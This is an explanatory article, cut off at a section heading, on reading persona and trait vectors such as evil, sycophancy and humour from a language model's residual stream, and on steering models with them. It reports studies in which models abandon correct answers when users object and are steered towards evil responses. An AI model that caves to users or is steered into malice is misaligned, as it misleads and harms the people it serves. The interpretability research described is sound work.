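# Reading character traits from a language model's residual stream

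## What the residual stream is and what counts as a trait

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. Most current models are transformers, which pass the tokens through a stack of similar layers. For each token, the transformer keeps a vector, or long list of numbers, and every layer adds its output to this vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

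In the past few years researchers have used the residual stream to measure how sycophantic, malicious or humorous a model is being, and how far it has moved from the helpful character its developers trained into it. Roughly, they record vectors from the stream while the model responds, average them and compare the averages. The meaning of the resulting number depends on what those vectors contain and on what the researchers count as character.

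### One token's path through the model

Suppose the input is "Michael Jordan plays", an example from Beckmann and Butlin (2026), *Where is the Mind?*. The model looks up the last token, "plays", in a table called the embedding matrix and gets a vector. At this stage the vector encodes little beyond the token's identity, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model often used in research on traits, this vector has 3,584 numbers, and the model has 28 layers. *Reviser* (2026) lists the full dimensions.

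Each layer then does two things. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small feed-forward network, processes the token's vector by itself. Both blocks compute an output of the same length as the stream and add it on. If h is the stream as it enters the layer, then

h′ = h + attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here attention(h) is shorthand, since the attention block also uses the vectors of earlier tokens. The result, h_next, is the post-MLP activation. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) records this vector, usually at the middle layer. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary (152,064 tokens in Qwen2.5-7B). The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, and "basketball" should get a high probability.

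Now write a₁ and m₁ for the attention and MLP outputs of the first layer, a₂ and m₂ for those of the second, and h₀ for the embedding. Substituting each update into the next gives

h₁ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁

h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

The residual stream at any layer is the embedding plus everything that earlier blocks have added. This view of a transformer comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. Its contribution was to treat the stream as a channel that carries information between all the layers, and to use that picture to analyze how models work. The paper did not present the algebra as new, and it traced the architecture to older networks.

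One can split the sum further. An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel, and Elhage and colleagues showed that the usual way of combining them is equivalent to adding their separate outputs. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes the sum with one term per head and one per MLP. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 heads in each of its 28 layers, so its final stream is a sum of 813 vectors: 784 from heads, 28 from MLPs and one from the embedding.

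The sum is exact, but its terms are not independent. The second layer computes m₂ from a stream that already contains a₁, m₁ and a₂, so removing an early term changes most of the later ones. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) point out in the course notes *Formulation* that one can still move the unembedding matrix inside the sum to see how much each component adds to the score of each possible next token.

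The width of the stream grows slowly with the size of the model. The 7B and 32B models in *Olmo 3* (2025) have 4,096 and 5,120 dimensions, over 32 and 64 layers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, some two hundred times as many as Qwen2.5-7B, yet *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives its hidden dimension as 7,168, exactly twice Qwen's. (DeepSeek-V4 also runs several streams in parallel, which complicates the picture above.)

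### Where normalisation enters

The two update equations leave something out. In Qwen2.5 each block first passes its input through RMSNorm, an operation that divides a vector by the root-mean-square size of its coordinates and then multiplies every coordinate by a learned weight. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, write out the full version:

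h′ = h + attention(RMSNorm(h))

h_next = h′ + MLP(RMSNorm(h′))

RMSNorm normalises only the copy of the stream that goes into the block. The stream itself is not rescaled, so the unrolled sum still holds. The model applies one last RMSNorm just before the unembedding. This arrangement is called pre-normalisation, and the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives stable training as the reason for it. Because the copy is normalised, a block's input depends almost entirely on the direction of the stream vector, not its length.

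Researchers mostly work around normalisation in their analyses. Elhage and colleagues observed that its learned weights can be merged into the block's matrices, which leaves only division by a number that varies from token to token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats this division as a reweighting of the terms in the sum.

Models differ in where they normalise. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a model family that normalises each block's output instead of its input, and Olmo 3 does the same. Google's open models Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalise both, according to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025). In all of these models the stream is still a plain sum, but the outputs are normalised before they are added. The earliest transformers normalised after the addition, which rescaled the whole stream at every step, so their stream was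 not a plain sum.

### Reading, writing and subspaces

Interpretability researchers say that a block "reads from" the stream and "writes to" it, and both terms refer to multiplication by a matrix. An attention head in Qwen2.5-7B multiplies the 3,584-number vector by matrices that each produce only 128 numbers, works with those, and multiplies the result by another matrix to get back to 3,584. Its output therefore always lies in a subspace of at most 128 dimensions. Two heads that use non-overlapping subspaces do not interfere with each other. A block twenty layers later can read what an earlier head wrote if its reading matrix covers that head's subspace and nothing in between has overwritten the output.

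Elhage and colleagues argued for this picture mostly from the architecture. *Talking Heads* found it at work in trained models. The study traced a mechanism that suppresses certain list items in two language models, and found that early layers write the relevant information into small subspaces that later layers read. In GPT-2, a subspace with only three dimensions tracks the position of items in a list. When a prompt has many items, they crowd this subspace and the model has trouble copying the right one. Edits based on these findings raised the model's accuracy on a synthetic list-recall task, often by more than 20%. A successful intervention is better evidence than a pattern in the weights, though a list position is much simpler than a trait.

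Space in the stream is also scarce. Each MLP in Qwen2.5-7B has 18,944 neurons, or about 530,000 over the whole model, and all of them write into the same 3,584 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues called the stream a bottleneck for this reason and expected such vectors to be unusually hard to interpret. They chose to study the connections between layers rather than the stream itself. Researchers who measure traits do study the stream directly, and it is not obvious in advance that this should work.

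### Only attention moves information between tokens

The MLP handles each token's vector separately, so any information about "Michael Jordan" in the stream at "plays" must have arrived through attention. An attention head computes a query vector from the stream at "plays" and compares it with a key vector from each token up to and including "plays". Tokens whose keys match the query better get larger weights. The head then uses these weights to sum the tokens' value vectors, and writes the result into the stream at "plays". In Beckmann and Butlin's simplified account, one head carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", MLPs combine the two and add the association with basketball, and another head carries that association to the last token.

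For Llama 3 70B, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 links from earlier tokens into the 101st token of a text (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions), each carrying a signal of 128 numbers.

Measuring a trait depends on attention, which lets the stream at an unremarkable word like "the" hold information about the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), the user's message and the tone of the response so far. Without attention, the vector at a token would depend on that token alone, and an average over a response would amount to a weighted word count. However, attention also lets the vector hold the response's topic or the wording of the instructions, which can be hard to separate from the trait.

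### Traits and personas

A trait is a behavioural disposition, such as sycophancy, that researchers score by applying a written rubric to a model's responses. A persona is a character the model can act as, described by a set of traits. A chat model's default persona is the Assistant.

Those are the clearest definitions in the literature, but papers don't use them consistently. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) states that nobody has yet defined "persona" precisely for language models and that recent papers use it interchangeably with trait, role and character. It doesn't try to settle the definition. Its own "personas" are Evil, Sycophantic, Impolite and Humorous, which are traits in the sense above. Each has a written description and a rubric, and a second language model scores responses from 0 to 100. For example, when asked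 about a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, a model that scores high on Evil advises keeping the money and returning the wallet empty.

*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) defines a persona as a consistent set of tendencies across responses, and separates it from the system prompt that brings it out. This distinction is worth keeping because a model told to be empathetic may not respond empathetically. The paper also measures a persona as an expected score, the average over all the responses that the model might generate to a given input under a given instruction. A disposition is then a property of the whole distribution of responses, so a single flattering answer isn't enough to show that a model is disposed to flatter.

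Other authors use "persona" to mean a whole character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a language model to an author and defines personas as the characters it learned to simulate from its training text, including real people, fictional people and fictional robots. The paper distinguishes the Assistant, which is one such character, from an AI assistant, which is the deployed system. Beckmann and Butlin define a persona more strictly, as a stable profile of dispositions that has broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits and can be identified again in another conversation. Many of the characters that a model can play would not meet this definition.

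Confusing traits with personas may not matter much for finding structure in the residual stream. Lu and colleagues ran the same procedure on 275 roles, such as editor and jester, and on 240 traits, such as methodical and flippant. Both times, the main direction of variation ran from Assistant-like entries to un-Assistant-like ones. The confusion matters more for interpreting a reading. A researcher can check a sycophancy reading against a sycophancy rubric, but a claim about a persona also requires that its traits occur together.

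Researchers have no agreed list of traits either. Moskvoretskii and colleagues chose theirs partly for safety relevance. Others start from the Big Five personality dimensions and extract one vector for each pole of each dimension, ten in all, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes.

Psychologists often measure personality by questionnaire, but a language model's answers to a questionnaire are a poor guide to what it does. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites several studies that compared self-report with behaviour trait by trait and found that the two did not match. Scoring a model's ordinary responses avoids that problem but requires trusting the model that judges them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found high agreement between their judge and human raters, and they repeated the scoring with a second judge model.

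### Projection and cosine similarity

Researchers get a direction in the stream that stands for a trait by subtracting one average activation from another. To measure how much of the trait a given activation contains, they take the dot product of the activation and the trait direction, multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. Dividing the dot product by the length of the trait direction gives the projection, which is how far the activation extends along that direction. Dividing by the length of the activation as well gives the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between the two vectors.

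Take a stream with two dimensions instead of 3,584, and let the trait direction be (3, 4), which has length 5.

| Activation | Dot product with (3, 4) | Projection | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 24 | 4.8 | 0.96 |
| (8, 6) | 48 | 9.6 | 0.96 |
| (8, 0) | 24 | 4.8 | 0.60 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the activation from (4, 3) to (8, 6) doubles the projection but does not change the cosine. The activations (4, 3) and (8, 0) have the same projection because the second, although it points well away from the trait direction, is longer. An activation perpendicular to the trait direction has a projection of zero, whatever its length.

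Lu and colleagues track a conversation by projecting the activations of each turn onto the Assistant Axis, which is the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over many other characters. They use cosines to find which traits go with the axis, because that question is only about direction. "Transparent" and "grounded" lie towards the Assistant end, and "enigmatic" and "subversive" lie towards the other.

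Hu and colleagues use the cosine to compare what a block writes to the stream with what is already there. They interpret a value near zero as the block adding something new, a positive value as strengthening something already present, and a negative value as erasing it. In the Qwen2.5 models, erasure dominates the first half of the network and strengthening dominates later. In the 7B chat model, the change happens between layers 17 and 20 of 28, depending on the test questions. Elhage and colleagues had seen only hints that some neurons and heads erase old information.

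In thousands of dimensions, even a small cosine can indicate that two vectors are related. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted trait vectors from early training checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and compared them with the vectors from the end of pretraining. The earliest had a cosine of about 0.3 with their final versions, an angle of roughly 73 degrees. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.016 in size. This is a weak baseline, because real activations are not random, but 0.3 is almost 20 times higher. Adding the early vectors to the residual stream of the finished chat model also pushed its responses towards the trait.

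## How responses become a trait vector, step by step

Most researchers who measure traits in the residual stream follow a procedure from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). They have a model answer the same questions under two instructions, one asking for the trait and one for its opposite. They then average the residual stream over each set of responses and subtract one average from the other to get the trait vector.

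Many later papers use this procedure with small changes. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) includes the full prompts for six traits, four of which use prompts from Chen and colleagues.

### Opposing prompts and shared questions

The procedure starts with a trait's name and a short description. A strong language model expands these into five pairs of system prompts, a list of questions and a scoring rubric. Izawa and colleagues use 20 questions to build the vector and keep another 20 for testing it. Asking the first 20 questions under each of the ten prompts gives 200 responses, half under trait prompts and half under controls.

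In one pair for the trait Evil, the trait prompt instructs the model to show malice and focus on harming people, while the control prompt instructs it to be ethical and focus on human wellbeing. Izawa and colleagues call the control prompts "neutral", but many of them instruct the model to show the opposite of the trait. The sycophancy controls, for example, instruct it to put accuracy first even when that means disagreeing with the user.

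The control side gets an instruction too, because without one the vector would also contain the difference between a model that has special instructions and a model that doesn't. Asking both sides the same questions also removes differences in topic. Using five wordings makes the vector less dependent on the quirks of any one prompt.

The questions give the model a chance to show the trait without telling it to. For example, Lu and colleagues asked "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?", which an acerbic character and a diplomatic one should answer differently. Requesting an acerbic reply would make both characters' answers more acerbic and shrink the contrast between them.

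These controls are imperfect. Izawa and colleagues begin every trait prompt for Evil by telling the model that it is an evil assistant, and every control prompt by telling it that it is a helpful one. Averaging over five wordings cannot remove a phrase that all five share, and attention can carry information about that phrase into the residual stream at every token of the response. For Passionate, one trait prompt allows exclamation points and its control forbids them, so the vector probably reflects punctuation as well as passion.

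### Filtering with a judge model

A chat model doesn't always follow its system prompt. It may refuse to play an evil assistant, and counting that refusal as an evil response would add the opposite of the trait to the average. Researchers therefore have a judge model, usually GPT-4.1-mini, score every response from 0 to 100 for the trait and again for coherence. The coherence score screens out garbled text, which could otherwise distort the averages. In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) reproduced the procedure for seven traits and kept only responses that scored at least 50 on both scales.

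Izawa and colleagues compute the score from the 20 tokens the judge model is most likely to output. They keep the tokens that are whole numbers from 0 to 100 and average them, giving more weight to the likelier ones. If 80 has a weight of 0.6 and 90 has a weight of 0.4, the score is 84.

Papers use different rules for keeping responses. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built a vector for altruism from 50 moral dilemmas, with five instructions that encouraged altruism and five that discouraged it. They kept a pair of responses only if the altruistic one scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50, so even a pair scoring 51 and 49 would pass. For their trait vectors, Lu and colleagues required a gap of at least 50 points within a pair, which gives a cleaner contrast but discards more data.

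To check the judge model, Izawa and colleagues asked three people to pick the response in each pair that showed more of the trait. The people agreed with the judge 92.8% of the time. But each pair contained one response that scored above 80 and one that scored between 10 and 30, so the test shows little about responses near the cut-off of 50. More reassuringly, Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the whole extraction with their second judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For all four of their traits, the new vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93 with the old one, so the choice between these two judges seems to matter little.

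The coherence filter works less well for hallucination. Its rubric reserves the top score for responses without hallucinations, but the hallucination vector requires responses that do hallucinate. The two filters therefore conflict, and they may favour fabrications that the judge model did not detect.

Sometimes no trait responses pass, which leaves nothing to average. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) applied the same procedure to 53 traits in two open models. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, refused to produce evil responses when the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt, so the researchers extracted the vector from a fine-tuned variant and transferred it to the original model. But Wu and Henriksson report results for an evil vector in gpt-oss-20b with a prompt that also calls for evil intentions, so the refusals may depend on details of the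 prompts or the sampling.

If the set is empty, the model did not produce the examples this method needs, but it may still have a direction for the trait.

### Recording and averaging

Researchers next feed each prompt and its finished response back through the model and save the residual stream at every token of the response. Sun and Zhang call this teacher forcing, because the model processes a fixed text instead of choosing its own next tokens. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the second pass gives the same activations as the original generation, apart from rounding errors.

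A response of 200 tokens gives 200 vectors at each layer. Researchers average these into one vector for the response, then average the response vectors on each side. They can do this at every layer and choose later which one to use.

Averaging within each response before averaging across responses gives every response equal weight, whatever its length. Pooling all the tokens on each side directly would give longer responses more weight. If a question then drew a long answer under the trait prompt and a short one under the control prompt, its topic would weigh more on the trait side, and subtraction would not fully remove it. This is a realistic worry for a trait like apathy, since Wu and Henriksson's prompt for it asks for minimal engagement.

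Wu and Henriksson computed vectors from the average over the response's tokens, the average over the prompt's tokens, and the last token of the prompt, where the model has read its instructions but has not yet written anything. In their experiments they used the response average, which discards any information about where in the response the trait appeared.

### Subtraction in three dimensions

If h̄ is the average activation of one response, the trait vector v at a given layer is

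v = (average of h̄ over trait responses) − (average of h̄ over control responses)

Take a stream with three dimensions and a model that answers two questions. Let the first coordinate carry the trait, the second something common to all these responses, such as being in English, and the third the topic of the question. (In a real model, these things would not line up with single coordinates.)

| | Trait response | Control response | Difference |
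|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Question 2 | (4, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 2) | (3, 0, 0) |
| Average | (3, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 0) |

The trait vector is (2, 0, 0). The second coordinate cancels because it is the same in every response. The third differs between the questions, but it cancels too because each question appears once on each side.

Suppose the model writes a new response whose average activation is (2.5, 0, 3). Its dot product with (2, 0, 0) is 5, and dividing by the vector's length of 2 gives a projection of 2.5. For comparison, the average trait response has a projection of 3 and the average control response has a projection of 1, so the midpoint is 2 and the new response falls slightly on the trait side. Its third coordinate is higher than that of any response in the table, but this does not affect the projection.

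The cancellation depends on keeping the two sides balanced. Suppose the filter removes the control response to question 2 but keeps the matching trait response. The control average is then (1, 1, 0), and the trait vector becomes (3, 1, 1) − (1, 1, 0) = (2, 0, 1), which includes some of the topic.

A response at (1, 0, 3) shows no more of the trait than the controls did but is heavily about the topic. With the balanced vector, it scores 1, below the midpoint of 2, so it is correctly classified as not showing the trait. With the unbalanced vector, it scores 2.24, above the midpoint of 2.01, and is wrongly classified as showing it. Sun and Zhang avoid this by keeping or dropping responses in pairs. Losing one response also skews the vector less when there are a hundred on each side.

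Even with a balanced set, subtraction removes only the content that the two sides share. In the lost-wallet example from Moskvoretskii and colleagues, the evil response is about keeping the cash, while a kind one would probably be about returning it. The responses differ in subject matter as well as character, and subtraction keeps both differences. Averaging over 20 questions dilutes whatever is specific to wallets, but not what recurs across questions, such as words about harm or a particular tone.

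### Reading new responses

Sun and Zhang used their altruism vector to read responses that they had not used to build it. Qwen2.5-7B played six economic games, including the Dictator Game, in which one player receives $100 and decides how much to give to another. The researchers sampled 50 responses per game under each of 11 conditions: five altruistic instructions, five self-interested ones and no instruction. They averaged the activations over each response and took the dot product of that average with the trait vector. They did not divide by the vector's length, so in the example above they would get 5 against a midpoint of 4 instead of 2.5 against 2, but the responses would be in the same order.

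Altruistic instructions led to higher readings than self-interested ones, and the judge model's scores showed the same pattern. This is a basic check that the vector responds as it should, and a fairly easy one, because the researchers had also used altruistic and self-interested instructions to build it.

Responses generated without instructions had about the same readings and scores as the self-interested ones. Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may be self-interested by default in these games, or that selfishness may lie along a direction the altruism vector doesn't capture. In either case, you can't tell an ordinary response from a deliberately selfish one from a low reading on this vector.

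### How much the vector depends on the recipe

The choice of control affects what a vector means. *BILLY* (2025) describes vectors for whole characters, such as an environmentalist, which have no obvious opposite. Its control is a standard prompt telling the model to be a helpful assistant. The resulting vector runs from the model's default behaviour to the character. It also includes whatever changes when a model takes on any character, which an opposing control would partly cancel.

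*Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses a recipe that differs more from the others, based on a method that Rimsky and colleagues published in 2024. For each of the Big Five personality traits, it uses 200 pairs of sentences, one showing the trait's high pole and the other its low pole. The sentences in a pair match in length, topic and syntax, which controls for all three directly. The model only reads the sentences, and the researchers record the residual stream at the last token. The resulting vector may capture how the model represents a trait in someone else's text, which may differ from how it represents its own manner. The researchers reverse the vector's sign to get the low pole, so they assume, for example, that low conscientiousness is exactly opposite to high conscientiousness.

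Which model writes the prompts seems to matter less. *PERSONA* (2026) used several models to write the contrasting prompts, extracted vectors with each set and added them to Llama 3 8B. Prompts from larger models improved scores on a personality benchmark only slightly.

That experiment measured how well the vectors change behaviour, though, and vectors can pass such a test while pointing in quite different directions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues demonstrated this for Evil. They were working with base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, so they could not use system prompts in the normal way. They tried three formats instead:

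- a description of a character called Alex, followed by a hypothetical situation for the model to continue
- a dialogue that stops just before Alex's next turn
- a story, with example stories to establish the character

The filter kept 72% of the generated pairs for descriptions, 28% for stories and 14% for dialogues. Vectors from all three formats made Olmo 3 7B respond more evilly when the researchers added them to the stream, and in most cases this also worked when they tested a vector on another format. Yet the cosine between any two of the vectors was below 0.5, so they were more than 60 degrees apart. The same was true in a second model, Apertus-8B.

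The vectors also produced different kinds of evil. Harm as a means to an end was the most common kind for all three. In Olmo 3, however, the dialogue vector produced more harm in the name of ideals and very little sadism.

I would be wrong, then, to speak of "the" evil direction in a model as if there were only one to find.

The vector depended heavily on the format of the prompts and very little on the choice of judge model. An evil vector is therefore more precisely a vector for evil as elicited by a particular set of prompts.

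### Role vectors

Lu and colleagues adapted the procedure from traits to whole characters, using the chat models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With the help of Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, including human characters such as a gamer and non-human ones such as a hive. Each role has five system prompts, and all roles share 240 questions. Each model therefore produces 1,200 responses per role, or 330,000 in total.

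The judge model sorts these responses into categories instead of scoring them from 0 to 100. A response is "fully role-playing" if the model takes on the character and doesn't mention being an AI. It is "somewhat role-playing" if the model still identifies as an AI but shows some of the character's attributes. The researchers discard responses in which the model refuses or doesn't take on the role.

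For each role, they average the post-MLP activations at the middle layer over the tokens of the remaining responses. They do this separately for the two categories, so a role can have two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". They require at least ten responses for each vector. After filtering, they have 448 role vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama.

The minimum of ten is low, given that each role starts with 1,200 responses. Ten surviving responses might cover only a few of the 240 questions, and the vector would then contain the topics of those questions, as in the unbalanced example above.

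A role vector is also a plain average, with nothing subtracted as in a trait vector, so it contains everything the model's responses have in common as well as the character. Isolating what is distinctive about a ghost or an editor requires comparing its vector with those of other roles.

### Principal components and persona space

Lu and colleagues made this comparison with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the main ways in which a set of vectors differ. They first subtracted the average of all the role vectors from each one, which removes what the roles share. The first principal component, or PC1, is the direction along which the resulting vectors spread out the most. The second is the direction with the most spread among those perpendicular to the first, and so on.

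Suppose four roles in two dimensions lie at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) after subtracting the average. Their squared distances from the centre are 9, 9, 1 and 1, for a total of 20. The horizontal direction accounts for 18 of this, so PC1 is horizontal and explains 90% of the variance. The vertical direction explains the other 10%.

In the real models, a few components accounted for most of the differences between roles. The stream has thousands of dimensions, but 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama were enough to explain 70% of the variance. Lu and colleagues call this low-dimensional space "persona space". They also ran the analysis on vectors for 240 traits, which they made with opposing prompts, and needed only 4, 4 and 7 components to explain the same share.

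These percentages describe differences between averages. Averaging over hundreds of responses to the same questions removes most of the variation that has nothing to do with the role. By contrast, in 18,777 Assistant responses from a dataset of real chats, the components of persona space explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations, depending on the model. The researchers suggest that the rest mostly reflects the content and syntax of the responses.

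So persona space captures most of the average differences between roles, but only a minority of the differences between ordinary responses. Even that minority may not be purely about persona. For example, a bard writes more verse than a consultant, so an ordinary request for a poem could also move activations along a direction that separates the two.

PCA doesn't label its components, so Lu and colleagues interpreted each one by looking at which roles had the highest and lowest cosine similarity with it. PC1 had fantastical characters such as bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The order of roles along PC1 was very similar in all three models, with pairwise correlations above 0.92.

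Later components were less consistent across models. PC2 seemed to run from collective to individual characters in Qwen and Llama, but from informal to systematic ones in Gemma. The researchers found these components harder to interpret and did not test their interpretations by steering.

They then checked where the default Assistant falls on each component, using a scale from 0 for the role with the lowest projection to 1 for the role with the highest. The Assistant was 0.03 from one end of PC1, the main component, and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearest end of the other nine they examined. Because the Assistant was extreme only on PC1, they thought PC1 might measure similarity to the Assistant.

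The researchers also tested whether this structure comes from chat training. They ran the Gemma chat model's responses through the corresponding base model and repeated the analysis. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model. Much of persona space therefore seems to exist before a model is trained as an Assistant. But the base model only processed these responses and did not generate them, so the result concerns how it represents characters in text rather than how it behaves.

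### Computing the Assistant Axis

PC1 could have served as the measure of how Assistant-like a model is being. Lu and colleagues instead computed that direction explicitly:

Assistant Axis = (average activation of the default Assistant) − (average of all fully role-playing role vectors)

For the first term, they generated another 1,200 responses to the same 240 questions. They asked each question once with each of four system prompts that tell the model to behave normally, such as "Respond as yourself", and once without a system prompt. The calculation is the same subtraction that produces a trait vector, except that the control is many other characters instead of a single opposite.

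The axis and PC1 are similar but not identical. Their cosine similarity was above 0.71 at each model's middle layer and above 0.60 at every layer. A cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, which is close for two directions in thousands of dimensions.

The axis is preferable mainly because PC1 may not measure the same thing in every model. PCA finds the largest source of variation, which may not be similarity to the Assistant. In Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier model than the Llama in the main experiments, PC1 did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the others, and the default Assistant was not at either end. PCA also leaves the sign of a component arbitrary, while the axis always points towards the Assistant.

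The two directions gave similar results in most experiments on the three main models. For example, the model moved away from the Assistant along both directions in conversations about therapy and AI consciousness. Lu and colleagues also stopped the projection from falling below a set level during generation in Qwen and Llama. This reduced harmful responses to jailbreaks more when they used the axis than when they used PC1.

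Subtracting the average role from the default Assistant gives a vector in any model, so the existence of the axis is not evidence that the model organises characters around the Assistant. The evidence comes from PCA, which found such a direction, PC1, in three models without using the default Assistant's activations to look for it.

The axis also depends on which characters are on the list. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their list of 275 roles is probably incomplete. A list with more roles like accountant and fewer like ghost would have a different average, which would change the axis's direction somewhat.

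## Why the stream is read rather than the heads and MLPs that write to it

The trait and role vectors in the last section all come from the residual stream at the end of a layer. Researchers could run the same subtraction on the output of a single attention head, MLP or neuron, but they rarely do. *Undercurrent* (2026), a paper on monitoring deployed models, calls the stream the standard site for probes, which are directions or simple classifiers that detect a property from activations. According to *MetaSteer* (2026), it is also the most common site for steering, in which researchers add a vector during generation to change the model's behaviour.

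Researchers read the residual stream partly for convenience, since every layer has one and its dimensions are always the same. Another argument for reading it comes from the architecture.

### The bottleneck at a single token

Take one token in Qwen2.5-7B at the end of layer 20 of 28. The remaining eight layers don't receive the output of any earlier head or MLP separately, only the stream. If the model has worked out something at this token that will affect the rest of the computation there, the stream must contain it. So if a disposition to flatter has formed at this token by layer 20 and shapes what the later layers do with it, the 3,584 numbers in the stream must reflect that disposition. (Models with several parallel streams need a different version of this argument.)

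A researcher who reads a single head might miss a trait that a different head wrote, or detect one that a later block erases. By the end of layer 20, 560 heads and 20 MLPs have written to the stream, and someone reading the stream doesn't need to know which of them produced the trait.

Averaging and subtraction are both linear, so the trait vector in the stream is exactly the sum of the trait vectors of everything that has written to it:

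v_stream = v_embedding + (sum of v over earlier heads) + (sum of v over earlier MLPs)

The embedding term is just the difference between the words in the two sets of responses.

Whether reading the sum helps depends on how widely the model spreads the trait across components. Suppose 20 components write to the stream, and each one's output along the trait direction varies by about 0.2 between responses for unrelated reasons. If each component also writes 0.1 more when a response shows the trait, the trait is hard to read from any single component, because the signal is half the size of the noise. In the stream, the signals add up to 2, while the noise grows only to about 0.9 because independent variations partly cancel, so the trait is much easier to read there.

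Now suppose one component carries the whole trait, with a signal of 1. That signal is five times the noise when the component is read on its own, but only slightly larger than the combined noise of 0.9 in the stream.

The bottleneck argument also has a limit, because an attention head in layer 25 can fetch information from earlier tokens that the current token's stream may not yet contain at layer 20. For example, if a user doubts an answer, information about that doubt could stay at the user's tokens until a later layer reads it.

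Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, found heads that seem to work this way. They studied a narrow form of sycophancy, in which a model gives a correct answer and then abandons it when the user objects. In Gemma-3-4B, they compared the 32 heads whose outputs best predicted this behaviour with the 32 that predicted it worst. While the model wrote its second answer, the best predictors attended mostly to the later part of the dialogue, including the user's objection and the model's apology. The worst predictors spread their attention more evenly.

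A reading from one token's stream could miss a trait if it is taken at a layer before attention heads bring in information about that trait from earlier tokens. All the information a layer passes on is held across the streams of every token so far, and the reading covers only one of them.

### What else the stream carries

A trait in the stream shares it with the topic, the syntax and any facts the model has recalled. This is probably why persona space accounts for only a minority of the differences between ordinary responses.

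Izawa and colleagues call this other material "off-target noise" and blame it for the garbled text that strong steering often produces. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B answered a question about recycling under a prompt that called for humour. Without steering, the answer scored 78 out of 100 for coherence. When the Humorous vector was added to the stream at a strength of 1, the score fell to 46. At a strength of 2 it fell to 2, and the model mostly repeated the word "like". Standard benchmarks can miss this kind of collapse. For five of the six traits, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5%.

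### Three heads in each model

Izawa and colleagues looked for the components that produce the traits, to find a cleaner place to steer. They studied six traits in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and a defeatist manner they call "loser". They extracted trait vectors from the inputs and outputs of every attention block and MLP, as well as the usual vectors from the stream.

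They then added each output vector back at the block it came from, while the model followed a control prompt. MLP outputs had little effect. In Qwen, the large increases in trait scores came from attention in layer 20, or layer 19 for hallucination. In Llama they came from attention in layer 14. (The direction of the trait vector in the stream also changes sharply at these layers.)

To find which heads were responsible, the researchers gave each head a contribution score. They multiplied the head's trait vector by the matrix that writes the head's output to the stream, then took the dot product of the result with the trait vector of the whole attention block.

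Suppose a block has three heads that write (4, 3), (0, 2) and (−1, −1). These add up to (3, 4), the block's trait vector. Each head's score is the dot product of what it writes with this vector, which gives 24, 8 and −7. The scores always add up to the squared length of the block's vector, here 25, so they show how much each head adds to the total or, like the third head, subtracts from it.

Heads 3, 5 and 28 in layer 20 stood out in Qwen, as did heads 24, 30 and 32 in layer 14 of Llama. For hallucination in Qwen, the researchers used heads 8, 9 and 11 in layer 19. A dot product favours heads with large outputs, so they repeated the ranking with cosine similarity and found the same heads. Steering any of these heads alone raised trait scores, though the most effective head depended on the trait.

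In another test, Qwen answered prompts that call for a trait while the outputs of high-scoring heads were set to zero, first in layer 20, then in layer 15 and then in layer 19. Trait scores fell sharply, while coherence and MMLU scores held steady. Removing random heads didn't have this effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the high-scoring heads to express traits. But because the test removed heads from three layers, it doesn't show that three heads in one layer account for the whole effect.

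Two larger models had a less tidy structure. In Gemma 3 12B, attention outputs in at least six layers between 18 and 28 strongly affected the trait. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the effective layers were 27, 32 and 39, and the best one differed between traits. A researcher using heads therefore has to search for them again in each model, and perhaps for each trait.

### Steering the heads instead of the stream

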